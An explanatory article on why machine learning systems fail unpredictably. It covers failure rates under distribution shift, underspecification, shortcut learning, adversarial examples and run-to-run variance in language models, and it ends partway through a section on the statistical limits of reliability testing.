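# Brittleness of machine learning systems: predicting that failures will occur without knowing in which inputs

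## What does it mean to know that a system will fail but not where?

Brittleness, in machine learning, is the tendency of a system to work well on most inputs but fail on others that people would not have singled out beforehand. It can be possible to predict how many such failures will occur without knowing which inputs will cause them. Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, labels photographs of skin spots as harmless or suspicious and errs on 1% of them. Over the next 10,000 photographs, its owners should expect about 100 errors. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is the square root of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 10, so roughly 95% of batches of this size will contain between 80 and 120 errors. The owners could budget for that many second opinions. They could not work out which patients to call back, because the 1% figure fits any set of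 100 photographs equally well, and there are more than 10²⁴¹ ways to pick 100 photographs out of 10,000.

### Failure rates and the inputs behind them

The input distribution of a system is how often each kind of input arrives, in testing or in use. The failure rate is the probability that an input drawn from a stated input distribution falls in the set on which the system fails. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper on aircraft systems, writes this as a sum, which in simplified notation is:

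failure rate = Σ P(x) · e(x), over all possible inputs x

Here P(x) is the relative frequency with which input x arrives, and e(x) is 1 if the system's response to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. There is nothing in between, because a model that has stopped learning is deterministic: the same photograph always gets the same answer, and that answer is always right or always wrong. Chance comes in only through the photographs that happen to arrive. To give one particular photograph a 1% chance of failure is therefore to describe what an observer knows about it, since the classifier's answer to it is already fixed. (Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so for them e(x) becomes a probability between 0 and 1.)

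A failure rate means little without the input distribution, P(x), behind it, and P(x) is hard to determine. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, a 2022 paper on safety arguments, argues that nobody can perfectly characterise the input distribution for self-driving cars, so any measured failure rate only approximates the rate on the road. The paper substitutes a measured rate that treats all inputs in the domain as equally likely, then recommends that testers choose inputs that reflect the conditions they expect.

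To measure how often a model fails, developers collect examples labeled with the correct answers. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model to bring its outputs as close to those answers as it can. The developers keep some examples back as a test set, then run the trained model on them and count the errors. Lohn (2020) observes in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that developers almost always draw the test set at random from the same pool as the training examples. The error rate on the test set therefore estimates the failure rate for that pool, and for other inputs only to the extent that they resemble it.

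Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. It can raise the failure rate even when the model is unchanged. Suppose the skin classifier fails on 40% of photographs taken in poor light and on 0.6% of all others. Poor light is a failure region, a set of related inputs on which the system fails much more often than on average. If 1% of the test photographs have poor light, the overall failure rate is 0.4% plus 0.594%, or about 1%. In a clinic where 20% of photographs have poor light, the same classifier would fail on about 8.5%.

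*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a fictional skin-cancer app that does very well in field tests. Its developers trained and tested it mainly on data from northern Europe, and it is much less accurate on dark skin. Researchers notice only years later, when late-stage diagnoses rise among Black patients. The inputs on which it fails are easy to describe, but the developers missed them because the test set contained too few to noticeably lower its average accuracy.

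Shift can also begin after a model has been working well. In 2008 researchers at Google found that searches about flu tracked the spread of the illness, and they built a model to predict outbreaks. According to CSET's *Why Robustness Is Key to Deploying AI*, the model was accurate at first, but by 2013 it was predicting twice as much flu as there was, and Google dropped it in 2015. Google released few details, so the cause is uncertain, but CSET's guess is that people had changed the way they searched, partly because Google had changed its own product.

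### The comparison with an actuary

A life insurance actuary can predict, within a margin, how many of 100,000 forty-year-olds will die next year, but not which ones. The analogy suggests that developers and insurers can treat the failures of a learned system the same way, by measuring the failure rate and setting aside money or spare capacity for the expected number, without knowing which cases will fail. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains that an insurer can observe only a person's outcome, which chance influences, so it estimates a risk from a large pool and assigns it to the person as a member of some class. The choice of class changes the estimate. A forty-year-old smoker has one risk as a forty-year-old and another as a smoker, just as a photograph taken in poor light has one failure rate among all photographs and another among dim ones. How far the analogy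 holds also depends on whether losses are independent, a condition that *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) finds sharply violated when many firms build on one AI model and it fails.

### How often, where and how badly

People who call a system brittle may mean that it fails too often, that it fails on inputs nobody can identify in advance, or that its failures do too much damage. Evidence about one of these may not be evidence about the others.

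How often a system fails depends on its failure rate and on whether that rate is measured per use or per hour. Lohn reported in 2020 that the best image classifiers ranked the correct label first for somewhat under 90% of images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and included it in their top five guesses for over 90%. These results were celebrated, but they still meant more than one failure per hundred uses. Safety standards for critical systems often count failures per hour. A camera system that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour, and Lohn calculated that it would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to reach one failure in a thousand hours, the most lenient level in aviation.

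Knowing where a system will fail means having a description of the failing inputs that someone can apply before the system runs. Two skin classifiers may both err on 1% of photographs, the first with its errors scattered and the second with most of them in poor light. Once someone has found the pattern, the second classifier's errors are easier to avoid, since a nurse can turn on a lamp and retake the picture. Until then, the second is arguably worse, because its errors are concentrated among patients at clinics with bad lighting while the average error rate stays low. Knowledge of where a system will fail also comes in degrees. A developer who knows that the classifier errs on 40% of dim photographs knows much more than the overall rate, but still cannot predict which dim photographs will fail.

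How much harm a failure does depends heavily on what surrounds the model. The car industry's safety standard, as Lohn summarises it, grades severity from light and moderate injuries up to life-threatening ones that the victim may not survive. It separately grades how likely the situation is and how easily a driver can control it. Pai gives the example of a neural network that looks for no-entry signs in video from a taxiing aircraft, so that the system can warn the crew before they enter a prohibited area. The safety assessment rates loss of the warning as minor and allows it once in a thousand flight hours, because the pilots are also looking for the signs. One missed image does not by itself cause the warning to be lost, since the software examines twelve images and confirms a sign when enough of them show it. If the aircraft relied on the network alone, the same error rate per image would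 presumably lead to a stricter rating.

### From expert systems to neural networks

This complaint predates modern machine learning. In the 1980s, the leading commercial hope of artificial intelligence was the expert system, a program in which engineers wrote down a specialist's knowledge, typically as if-then rules. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, called these programs brittle because they were difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had contemplated and usually "don't recognize their own limitations". One such program, MYCIN, advised physicians on blood infections and meningitis and scored on a par with experts in bacterial disease. If told that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy wrote that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most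 likely die of cholera long before then. A physician, he added, would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea as well.

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, extended this criticism to large software in general, which they found brittle "when confronted by problems that were not foreseen by its builders". They proposed a huge store of everyday facts that a program could use when its specialist rules did not cover a problem. They had considered machine learning as a solution but judged that it scaled badly without such a store. John Holland, a pioneer of programs that evolve their own rules, took roughly the opposite view. Bull's *Learning Classifier Systems* opens with a passage from the 1986 book *Induction*, in which Holland and his co-authors claim that systems able to generate and test new rules can perform and learn without the brittleness of most expert systems.

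Brittleness persisted after learning became the dominant method. In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2021) define it as failure to produce reasonable outcomes just beyond the boundaries of a system's expertise, and argue that it affects systems trained on large amounts of data as much as it did expert systems. The computer scientist Forbus, in a contribution published by the OECD, also uses the word for the dramatic effects that small changes in the input to a deep neural network can have. These failures are harder to anticipate than MYCIN's. A physician could have guessed that cholera lay near the edge of the program's competence, but a slightly altered photograph still looks like an ordinary case.

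In 2020, Lohn defined a brittle component as one that functions very well within some bounds but breaks readily outside them. He argued that neural networks do not fit this definition, because they fail too often even within their bounds to meet the standards for critical systems, and in his experiments their performance declined gradually outside them. The definition is still useful because it shows how much depends on knowing where the bounds are. Engineers who know the bounds can restrict the operational domain, meaning the conditions in which they intend the system to work. Lohn gives the example of keeping self-driving cars to sunny, dry places. Engineers cannot exclude a failure region this way if it lies inside the domain, among inputs that look routine.

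### Written rules and learned responses

Lohn compares two ways of building an automatic brake. In the conventional version, a designer decides how the car will respond to each combination of radar reading and speed, and writes those decisions into code. Colleagues can review the code, and testers can check that the car's responses match the design. In the learned version, no designer makes those decisions. The trained model produces the response when the car meets a scene, after testing and certification are over.

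Pai explains that aviation engineers assign numerical failure probabilities to aircraft hardware but deliberately not to software. Software faults are development mistakes, so the guidelines require rigorous work to find and correct them, with more work where a failure would do more harm. Pai expects regulators to require numerical targets for learned components too. Engineers would then have to describe a deterministic program by its long-run failure frequency, much as they describe a part that wears out. CSET, in an overview of AI safety, attributes the need for such targets to machine learning's lack of an equivalent to control theory, which lets engineers validate an aircraft as having an extremely low chance of failure. Many machine learning systems therefore go into use at the risk of meeting an unknown scenario that makes them fail.

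Hand-written programs and learned models differ here in degree. Lenat and colleagues were complaining about hand-written programs, and Eric Davis of the research firm Galois says in AFCEA's *Smashing the Brittleness of Machine Learning* that software engineering and cybersecurity went through the same phase. He also says that when his field applies a model to new data, it is hard to predict whether the model will work. The difference is clearest after a failure. When a hand-written braking program misses a pedestrian, an engineer can often trace the miss to a particular condition in the code and work out which other situations meet it. A learned model has no such condition to find, and one misread photograph is weak evidence about which others the model will misread.

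## Why can developers not say in advance which inputs will fail?

### The case that these systems are not brittle

If accuracy declines steadily as conditions get worse, developers can expect failures roughly wherever conditions are bad enough. Lohn tested this with 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. He degraded them in ten ways, each at ten strengths. The ten ways were three kinds of blur, three kinds of visual noise, darkening, brightening, hiding part of the picture with one large block, and hiding part of it with many small blocks. He then ran five standard image classifiers, without retraining them, on the degraded photographs.

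The networks' accuracy mostly fell gradually. Under one kind of blur, it declined in roughly a straight line and then levelled off far above random guessing. It fell more suddenly under some other degradations, and the networks had different weak points. One network, Inception, was comparatively stable against noise but did badly when the images became brighter or darker. All five networks lost more accuracy when many small blocks covered part of the picture than when one large block covered the same share. Lohn did not test people on these images, but he cites an earlier comparison by Geirhos and colleagues in which people outperformed machines on most degradations, though not always clearly.

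For speech, he compared published results for Deep Speech 2, a system that turns recordings into text, with those of human transcribers. The figures are word error rates, roughly the number of wrong words per hundred.

| Recordings | Deep Speech 2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Clear read speech | 5.15% | 5.83% |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.94% | 4.85% |
| Indian accents | 22.89% | 22.15% |
| Real background noise | 21.59% | 11.84% |
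| Simulated background noise | 42.55% | 31.33% |

Deep Speech 2 did slightly better than people on clear speech and worse with accents or noise, but it never broke down completely. Lohn takes this to suggest that the system is less robust than people, but that its performance declines gradually and by an amount comparable to theirs. He concedes that the training recordings may have included similar accents and noise. If they did, the results understate how much the system's performance would drop in conditions that were new to it.

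The trouble with this argument is that an average can fall smoothly while each single case fails abruptly. Suppose that each photograph has a threshold t, the strength of blur at which the classifier's answer changes from right to wrong. Then:

accuracy at blur strength s = share of photographs with t > s

If the thresholds of 1,000 photographs are spread evenly between blur levels 0 and 10, accuracy falls by ten percentage points with each step of blur, even though the system's answer for each photograph changes from right to wrong at a single level. (Real photographs can also flip back and forth, which this simple version ignores.) Similarly, an actuary's survival curve slopes gently although each person dies on one particular day. Lohn's curves would help a developer decide how much blur to tolerate, but not predict which of two equally blurred photographs will fail or anticipate errors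 on photographs with nothing visibly wrong.

### Equal test scores, different failures

Developers cannot say in advance which inputs will fail, partly because a test score does not show which of many possible models they have built. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-back test data. Those models may behave very differently on other inputs.

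D'Amour and colleagues use an epidemic as their simplest example. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others a day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days. Early case counts then grow at the rate β − 1/D. A forecaster can estimate that difference from the counts, but not β or D separately. If β = 0.3 and D = 10, cases initially grow at 0.2 a day, and about 30% of the population is infected at once at the peak. If β = 0.7 and D = 2, the early growth rate is the same, but the peak is under 5%. In the simulations that D'Amour and colleagues ran, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting procedure happened to start.

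Neural networks offer far more room for this, because they often have more adjustable numbers than training examples. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Two copies with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images could therefore be several points apart on pixelated ones, and the ordinary test score was a poor guide to which would do better.

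The copies also disagreed on ordinary images, with two of them giving different labels to 16% of the test set on average. Every copy gets about 24% of these images wrong, but not exactly the same ones. These figures imply that at least two-thirds of one copy's errors must be on images the other also gets wrong, while up to a third may depend on the seed. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs gathered by a different procedure, pairs of copies disagreed about half the time.

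D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in a system for detecting diabetic eye disease. They trained ten copies and tested them on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. Performance varied more between copies on these images than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of images from the new camera did not easily explain the difference. A similar experiment with skin photographs gave weaker evidence. Accuracy on one skin type varied between copies somewhat more than chance would suggest (p = 0.03), but the researchers had checked several types and called the result exploratory.

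A developer who knows where one model fails may not know where its replacement will fail. A team that retrains its skin classifier on the same data with the same code could get the same test score, but the new model could misdiagnose a partly different set of patients.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but that people don't want the model to respond to. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known case involving a model used to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on the image. In the test set, 80% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a drain.

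The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Patients without a drain most need the diagnosis, since an untreated collapsed lung can kill and a treated one is usually harmless.

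This gap alone does not prove that the model relied on drains. Collapsed lungs without a drain might be smaller and harder to see, or might have less accurate labels. A later external test, *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, makes the size explanation less likely. It sorted collapsed lungs by size and found that CheXNet, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had studied in a reproduction, did poorly on those without a drain in every size group. Earlier work had also found that such models perform differently on men and women, and the share of patients with drains differs by sex. When *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) balanced the data so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference in performance was no longer statistically significant.

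The developers had little chance of noticing the shortcut from their test results, because drains were as common in the test set as in the training set. Choosing the model with the best test score can even favour a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied strongly on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already suspected. The doctors may have known things the photograph did not show, so a model that ignored the ink would have scored lower on the test. But that model would have done better in a clinic where lesions are photographed before a doctor marks them.

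Other shortcuts bring no such advantage, and then the seed can determine how much a model relies on them. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. All of them matched human ratings about equally well. The researchers then measured how strongly each version linked professions to men or women. The correlation between these links and actual employment figures was about 0.3 for some versions and 0.7 for others.

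The failure is easy to describe, and even seems obvious, once someone has pointed out the drains. A radiologist found it by looking through the model's mistakes one at a time. Researchers have since built programs that search for groups of inputs on which a model fails, but somebody still has to recognise what the inputs in a group have in common.

### Rare kinds of input

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error. If one kind of fracture makes up a thousandth of the training images, it contributes only about a thousandth of that average, and the model has few examples to learn from. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994. It caught 98.1% of the 643 fractures in the test set, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, which are breaks in the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures therefore made up about 7 of the roughly 12 misses,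 though they were only an eighth of the cases.

The same study shows that developers cannot identify a model's weak spots just by finding the rarest kinds of example. In a collection of limb X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, only 11% of the abnormal images showed metal hardware such as surgical implants. The model's AUC on them was still 0.98, compared with 0.91 overall, because metal is easy to spot. Degenerative joint disease was present in 43% of the abnormal images, but the AUC there was only 0.76. Its signs are subtle, and the original labels had missed many cases. Rarity makes failure more likely, but how visible the signs are and how good the labels are can matter more.

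Someone also has to name the kinds before anyone can count them. The hip detector's labels recorded only whether there was a fracture, so a radiologist had to go back and record the type. No set of categories can be complete, because the ways of dividing up a population multiply quickly. Twenty yes-or-no attributes, such as the patient's sex or the presence of a drain, give more than a million combinations, about nine for every image in the chest X-ray collection. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues add that new treatments and diseases can make any list obsolete.

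### Errors close to almost every input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Such inputs exist for most image classifiers, even very accurate ones. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied how accurate classifiers can have adversarial examples, using an artificial task where they knew the right answer for every input. Each input was a point on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and a neural network had to classify each point by its sphere. The spheres were in 500-dimensional space, so each point was a list of 500 numbers.

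The network made no errors on 20 million random points. The researchers then started from random points and moved in small steps along the sphere, each time in the direction that made the network's answer worse. This search found that errors, though extremely rare, were close to practically every point. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest known error was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

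The explanation lies in the shape of spheres with many dimensions. Suppose that the errors cover 1% of the surface of a sphere of radius 1. To keep them as far as possible from everything else, one would gather them into a cap around the north pole. On an ordinary globe, this cap starts at a height of 0.98 above the plane of the equator, far from most of the surface. In n dimensions, however, the height of a random point has a standard deviation of only 1/√n, so nearly all points lie close to the equator. With 500 dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the surface starts at a height of about 0.10, and a typical point is only about that far from it. Gilmer and colleagues proved a general limit for this task, which holds up to a constant factor:

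average distance to the nearest error ≤ Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

Here p is the model's accuracy on the inner sphere and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which equals 2.33 for p = 0.99. No arrangement of the errors can make the distance exceed the cap, and the networks that the researchers trained came close to it. Doubling the distance would require an error rate of about one in 600,000 instead of one in 100.

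A model can be free of errors even when its inputs have many dimensions. With unlimited training data, a simpler network that suited the task learned a perfect solution. When trained on a million examples, the same network made no errors on 20 million random points, but well over half of its 500 internal coefficients were wrong. The wrong values cancelled out on a typical point, but an attacker can cause an error by finding a point where they do not.

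It is unclear how much of this carries over from spheres to photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, checked an assumption behind many of these theorems, that the examples of each class are spread widely over the space of possible inputs. They found instead that the images of each class occupied a share of the space that shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew. When they put their measurements into one of the theorems, the minimum probability it guaranteed was negative, so the theorem guaranteed nothing.

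They then attacked 192 networks trained on three image collections, each at four resolutions. Smaller changes were enough to fool the networks at higher resolutions, which is consistent with the geometric argument. For a classifier of seed photographs built on OpenAI's image model CLIP, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of images fell about tenfold as resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels a side. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that high-dimensional geometry probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

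Whatever causes these errors, nobody can describe the inputs that trigger them as a category, like inputs with poor light or a missing drain. They differ only slightly from ordinary images that the model handles correctly. This may matter little in everyday use, where such inputs are rare. Lohn points out that anyone with some knowledge of cars can drain the brake fluid, yet people do not call cars brittle for it. He adds that snow will not change how it falls in order to confuse a classifier. But an attacker can adapt to confuse the model and make the rare inputs on which it fails common.

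### Questions that people find easy

People often guess where a language model will fail from their own sense of difficulty. If it can solve a hard problem, they expect it to solve an easy one. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this expectation on several families of models. The models did better on questions that people found easier. But even the larger models, and those tuned to follow instructions, had no range of easy questions in which users could rely either on the model to answer correctly or on people to catch its errors.

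Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed on whether language models and people find the same inputs hard. Some of the clearest agreement comes from garden-path sentences, which lead the reader to a wrong first interpretation. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) found that, in every model family tested, larger models were closer to people in which of these sentences they got wrong. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) reports a similar trend across seven sentence structures, with one exception among the larger models. In that study, garden-path sentences were still harder for models, relative to the other structures, than for people.

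A correlation of this kind does not rule out surprising failures on single items. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models word puzzles with spelling restrictions. About 84% of people found the word "illicit", but the models missed it 98% of the time. The results for "loll" were almost the same, and both words contain a doubled consonant. The models also tended to agree with one another about which puzzles were hard more than any of them agreed with people, although the paper measured the two kinds of agreement differently.

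Stronger models can also succeed on items that people find hard. *The Shared Word* (2026) used Dutch word puzzles and compared each with three human judgments. Models generally did better on items that more people had got right, but GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three people had missed. The researchers examined these items by hand and found no single cause. Human difficulty is therefore less useful for predicting the model's remaining errors.

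In some applications, human judgments do not seem to help predict failures at all. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) combined results from studies in which language models graded short answers. Close agreement among human graders on a question did not reliably predict that the models' grades would match theirs. The paper suggests that models have trouble with children's spelling and with the way software splits text into pieces, neither of which troubles a teacher much. However, disagreement between graders is an imperfect measure of difficulty because it can also result from vague marking instructions.

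Developers also cannot simply ask the model which questions are hard. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested language models on a graduate economics exam, with a red herring added to some versions of the problems. In a separate conversation, each model also rated the difficulty of every problem without solving it. The red herring lowered the share of correct answers by about 13 percentage points on average, with the largest drop on problems the models had rated easy. The ratings did identify the very hardest problems, but below that level they had little to do with whether the answer was right.

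### Errors that move from run to run

All of these mechanisms cause failures on particular inputs, even if nobody knows which ones. Language models can also answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly a minute later, because they pick their words partly at random. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of several models' error is inconsistent in this way.

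Their method is easiest to see with a test that a model passes with probability p each time it tries. Score each pass as 1 and each failure as 0, and measure the error of a run as its squared distance from 1. The average error is 1 − p, which splits into two parts:

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The squared bias, (1 − p)², reflects how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and the variance, p(1 − p), reflects how much its results differ from run to run. If a model always fails the test, p is 0 and all of its error is bias. If it fails one time in ten, p is 0.9 and variance makes up 90% of the error. The researchers treated coding tasks essentially this way and used a related formula for multiple-choice questions.

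Two models can have the same 10% failure rate on 1,000 questions but fail in different ways. If one always fails the same 100 questions, its developers could find every failure by asking each question once. If the other fails on each question one time in ten, the list of questions it missed would change from run to run. Fixing the random seed would make its answers repeatable, but no easier to predict for a new question.

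Hägele and colleagues tested models released in 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. They collected at least 30 answers to most questions, which covered science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. To check whether this was only because models reason longer about harder questions, the researchers split the runs on each science question and programming task into a shorter and a longer half. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer runs, although their accuracy was about the same.

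Some of what the study counts as variance may be errors that occur consistently on particular inputs. On the multiple-choice questions, the researchers changed the worked examples in the prompt from run to run. An error that appears only after certain examples is random if the input is defined as the question alone, but not if it is defined as the whole prompt.

Averaging several answers to the same question reduces errors of this kind, but not fixed ones. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. Averaging works for exam questions but is much less useful for an AI agent that acts in the world, because actions such as sending an email cannot be averaged.

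A single test can also be misleading because results vary between runs. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 evaluation of twelve language models on medical assessment tasks, ran each model three times. Several made no errors on the runs they completed but failed completely on another. A single run might have placed them among the best. For this reason, some reliability measures for AI agents now score consistency across runs separately from accuracy.

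### What changes with more capable models

More capable models make fewer errors on most tests, but the remaining errors are not necessarily easier to locate. The evidence on this varies by mechanism.

Run-to-run variance seems to depend on how hard the task is. Hägele and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen3 family made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, variance also accounted for a smaller share of the larger models' error. On the hardest questions, its share tended to rise with model size because bias shrank faster than variance, though the researchers call this trend noisy. The trend was clearer in small networks they trained to imitate a step-by-step search for the lowest point of a curve. If the pattern holds for much larger models, a growing share of their failures on difficult tasks will vary from run to run instead of recurring on the same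 inputs. This extrapolates considerably from one family of fairly small models, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters in the study.

There is little recent evidence on underspecification. In 2020 D'Amour and colleagues repeated their ImageNet experiment with 30 copies of a larger classifier, first trained on a much larger set of images. Two copies disagreed on only 6.4% of ordinary test images. But the standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was still 1.9 points on images with altered contrast, compared with about 0.1 on ordinary images. Scale reduced disagreement on familiar inputs more than it reduced uncertainty about unfamiliar ones. Repeating the experiment with dozens of copies of a leading language model would be extremely expensive.

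Newer models still do unusually poorly on some groups of inputs, a problem researchers first noticed in earlier models. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested newer systems that process both images and text, some built for general use and others adapted for medicine. Good average accuracy again hid very poor results on particular diagnoses. Because the labels in the older chest X-ray collection came from written reports, the researchers repeated their main test on images where a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung. The paper presents these poor results as the problem that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described, but affecting a whole diagnosis instead of a visual subtype within one.

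Adversarial examples also persist, and raising image resolution, a common way to give a model more detail to work with, may make the problem worse. In the experiments by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, adding altered images to the training data made the CLIP-based classifier harder to fool on the seed photographs at every resolution. But the change needed to fool it fell almost sixfold as resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels a side, apparently because an attacker had more pixels to adjust.

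The most encouraging evidence comes from language models tested on well-defined subjects. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports that the models answered nearly all the questions correctly, and that most of their errors involved probability calculations or areas where scientific knowledge is still changing. A doctor could use that pattern to recognize a riskier question before asking it. However, different families of models gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions, so asking a second model would not always expose the mistake. The paper also warns against using results from a restricted multiple-choice test to measure clinical reliability. The models made so few errors that the pattern could easily look different on a larger set of questions.

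## How well can a failure rate be measured before deployment?

A model that makes no errors on a test probably has a low failure rate, but the rate may not be zero. The larger the test, the lower the rate developers can claim.

### The rule of three

Suppose the skin classifier labels n photographs and gets every one right. If its true failure rate is p and the photographs are independent draws from the input distribution, the probability of this clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

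(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 photographs without a failure, the developers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. To show that it is below one in a million, they need about three million photographs without a failure. The 95% means that if the failure rate were 3/n or higher, a run of n photographs without a failure would happen at most one time in twenty.

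If errors occur during the test, the 3 rises to about 4.7 for one error, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. A single error in three million tests therefore raises the bound from 1 in a million to about 1.6 in a million.

A classifier with a failure rate of exactly one in a million photographs has a 95% chance of failing at least once in a test of three million. To have a 95% chance of passing a test that allows no failures, it would need a failure rate of about one in 58 million. Developers must either build a system with a failure rate far below their target or run a longer test that allows a few failures.

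The tests must also be independent, and the testers must know the right answers. Ten photographs of the same mole provide much less evidence than ten photographs of moles on different patients. Label errors also limit how low a failure rate the tests can confirm. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in 2021 that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's standard test images were wrong. A perfect classifier would appear to fail on those images, so nobody could use the test set with its original labels to confirm a failure rate of one in a thousand.

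### Safety integrity levels

Before testing a system, engineers in critical industries decide how reliable it must be. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, which grade how rarely a function may fail. For functions that operate only occasionally, Lohn gives the approximate limits as one failure in 10 uses at level 1, one in 100 at level 2, one in 1,000 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 4. By the rule of three, 30 tests without a failure would be enough for level 1 and 30,000 for level 4. Running 30,000 tests is realistic for many image classifiers.

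For functions that run continuously, the standards count failures per hour. Aviation's levels run from one failure in a thousand hours to one in a billion, while the car industry's begin at one in a million. Lohn's figure of 0.99999997 for a camera system at aviation's most lenient level comes from this calculation:

10 images × 3,600 seconds = 36,000 images an hour

36,000 × 1,000 hours = 36 million images

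1 − 1/36,000,000 ≈ 0.99999997

The system may misread only one image in 36 million. To demonstrate this, it would have to read about 108 million independent, correctly labelled images without an error.

ImageNet classifiers have improved only a little since 2020, when Lohn put the best accuracy at somewhat under 90%. In 2023 Chen and colleagues at Google reported 91.1%. At ten images a second, a classifier with that accuracy would still make about 3,200 errors an hour. The comparison is harsh, since ImageNet has 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog that a car doesn't need to tell apart. Lohn grants that an error rate of one in a million may be an unfair goal for such a varied set of objects.

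The conversion also treats every misread image as a failure of the whole system. For the network that detects no-entry signs, Pai works in the other direction, from the allowed failure rate for the aircraft to the rate for each image. The safety assessment allows the detector to cause a lost warning in 4 of 10,000 flights. Pai assumes that an aircraft meets two signs per flight, so he allows 2 lost warnings per 10,000 signs. Suppose the software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least four of twelve images. If misses are independent, the network could miss the sign in 23% of images and still meet the target. But if glare hides the sign in all twelve images at once, the extra images don't help, and the network could miss only 0.02%. To judge the system, engineers therefore need to know how often errors occur together as well as the per-image error rate.

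### The limits of reliability testing

Two papers from 1993 showed that testing alone could not establish the reliability that aircraft and other critical systems need. Both were about conventional software, but their arguments don't depend on how the program works internally, so they apply equally to neural networks.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. A system at that limit would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years on average to produce a failure. If the system receives ten inputs a second, the limit is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input.

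Systems that people use rarely need much less testing. Butler and Finelli calculate that, if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with one input a day could reach the same target after about 1.3 years of testing, and a system with one input a month after 16 days. They warn that checking whether an answer is right often takes much longer than producing it. Checking a medical classifier's answer, for example, may mean waiting for a biopsy.

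Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much an observer can learn from a period without failures. If the observer begins with no opinion about the failure rate, and the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

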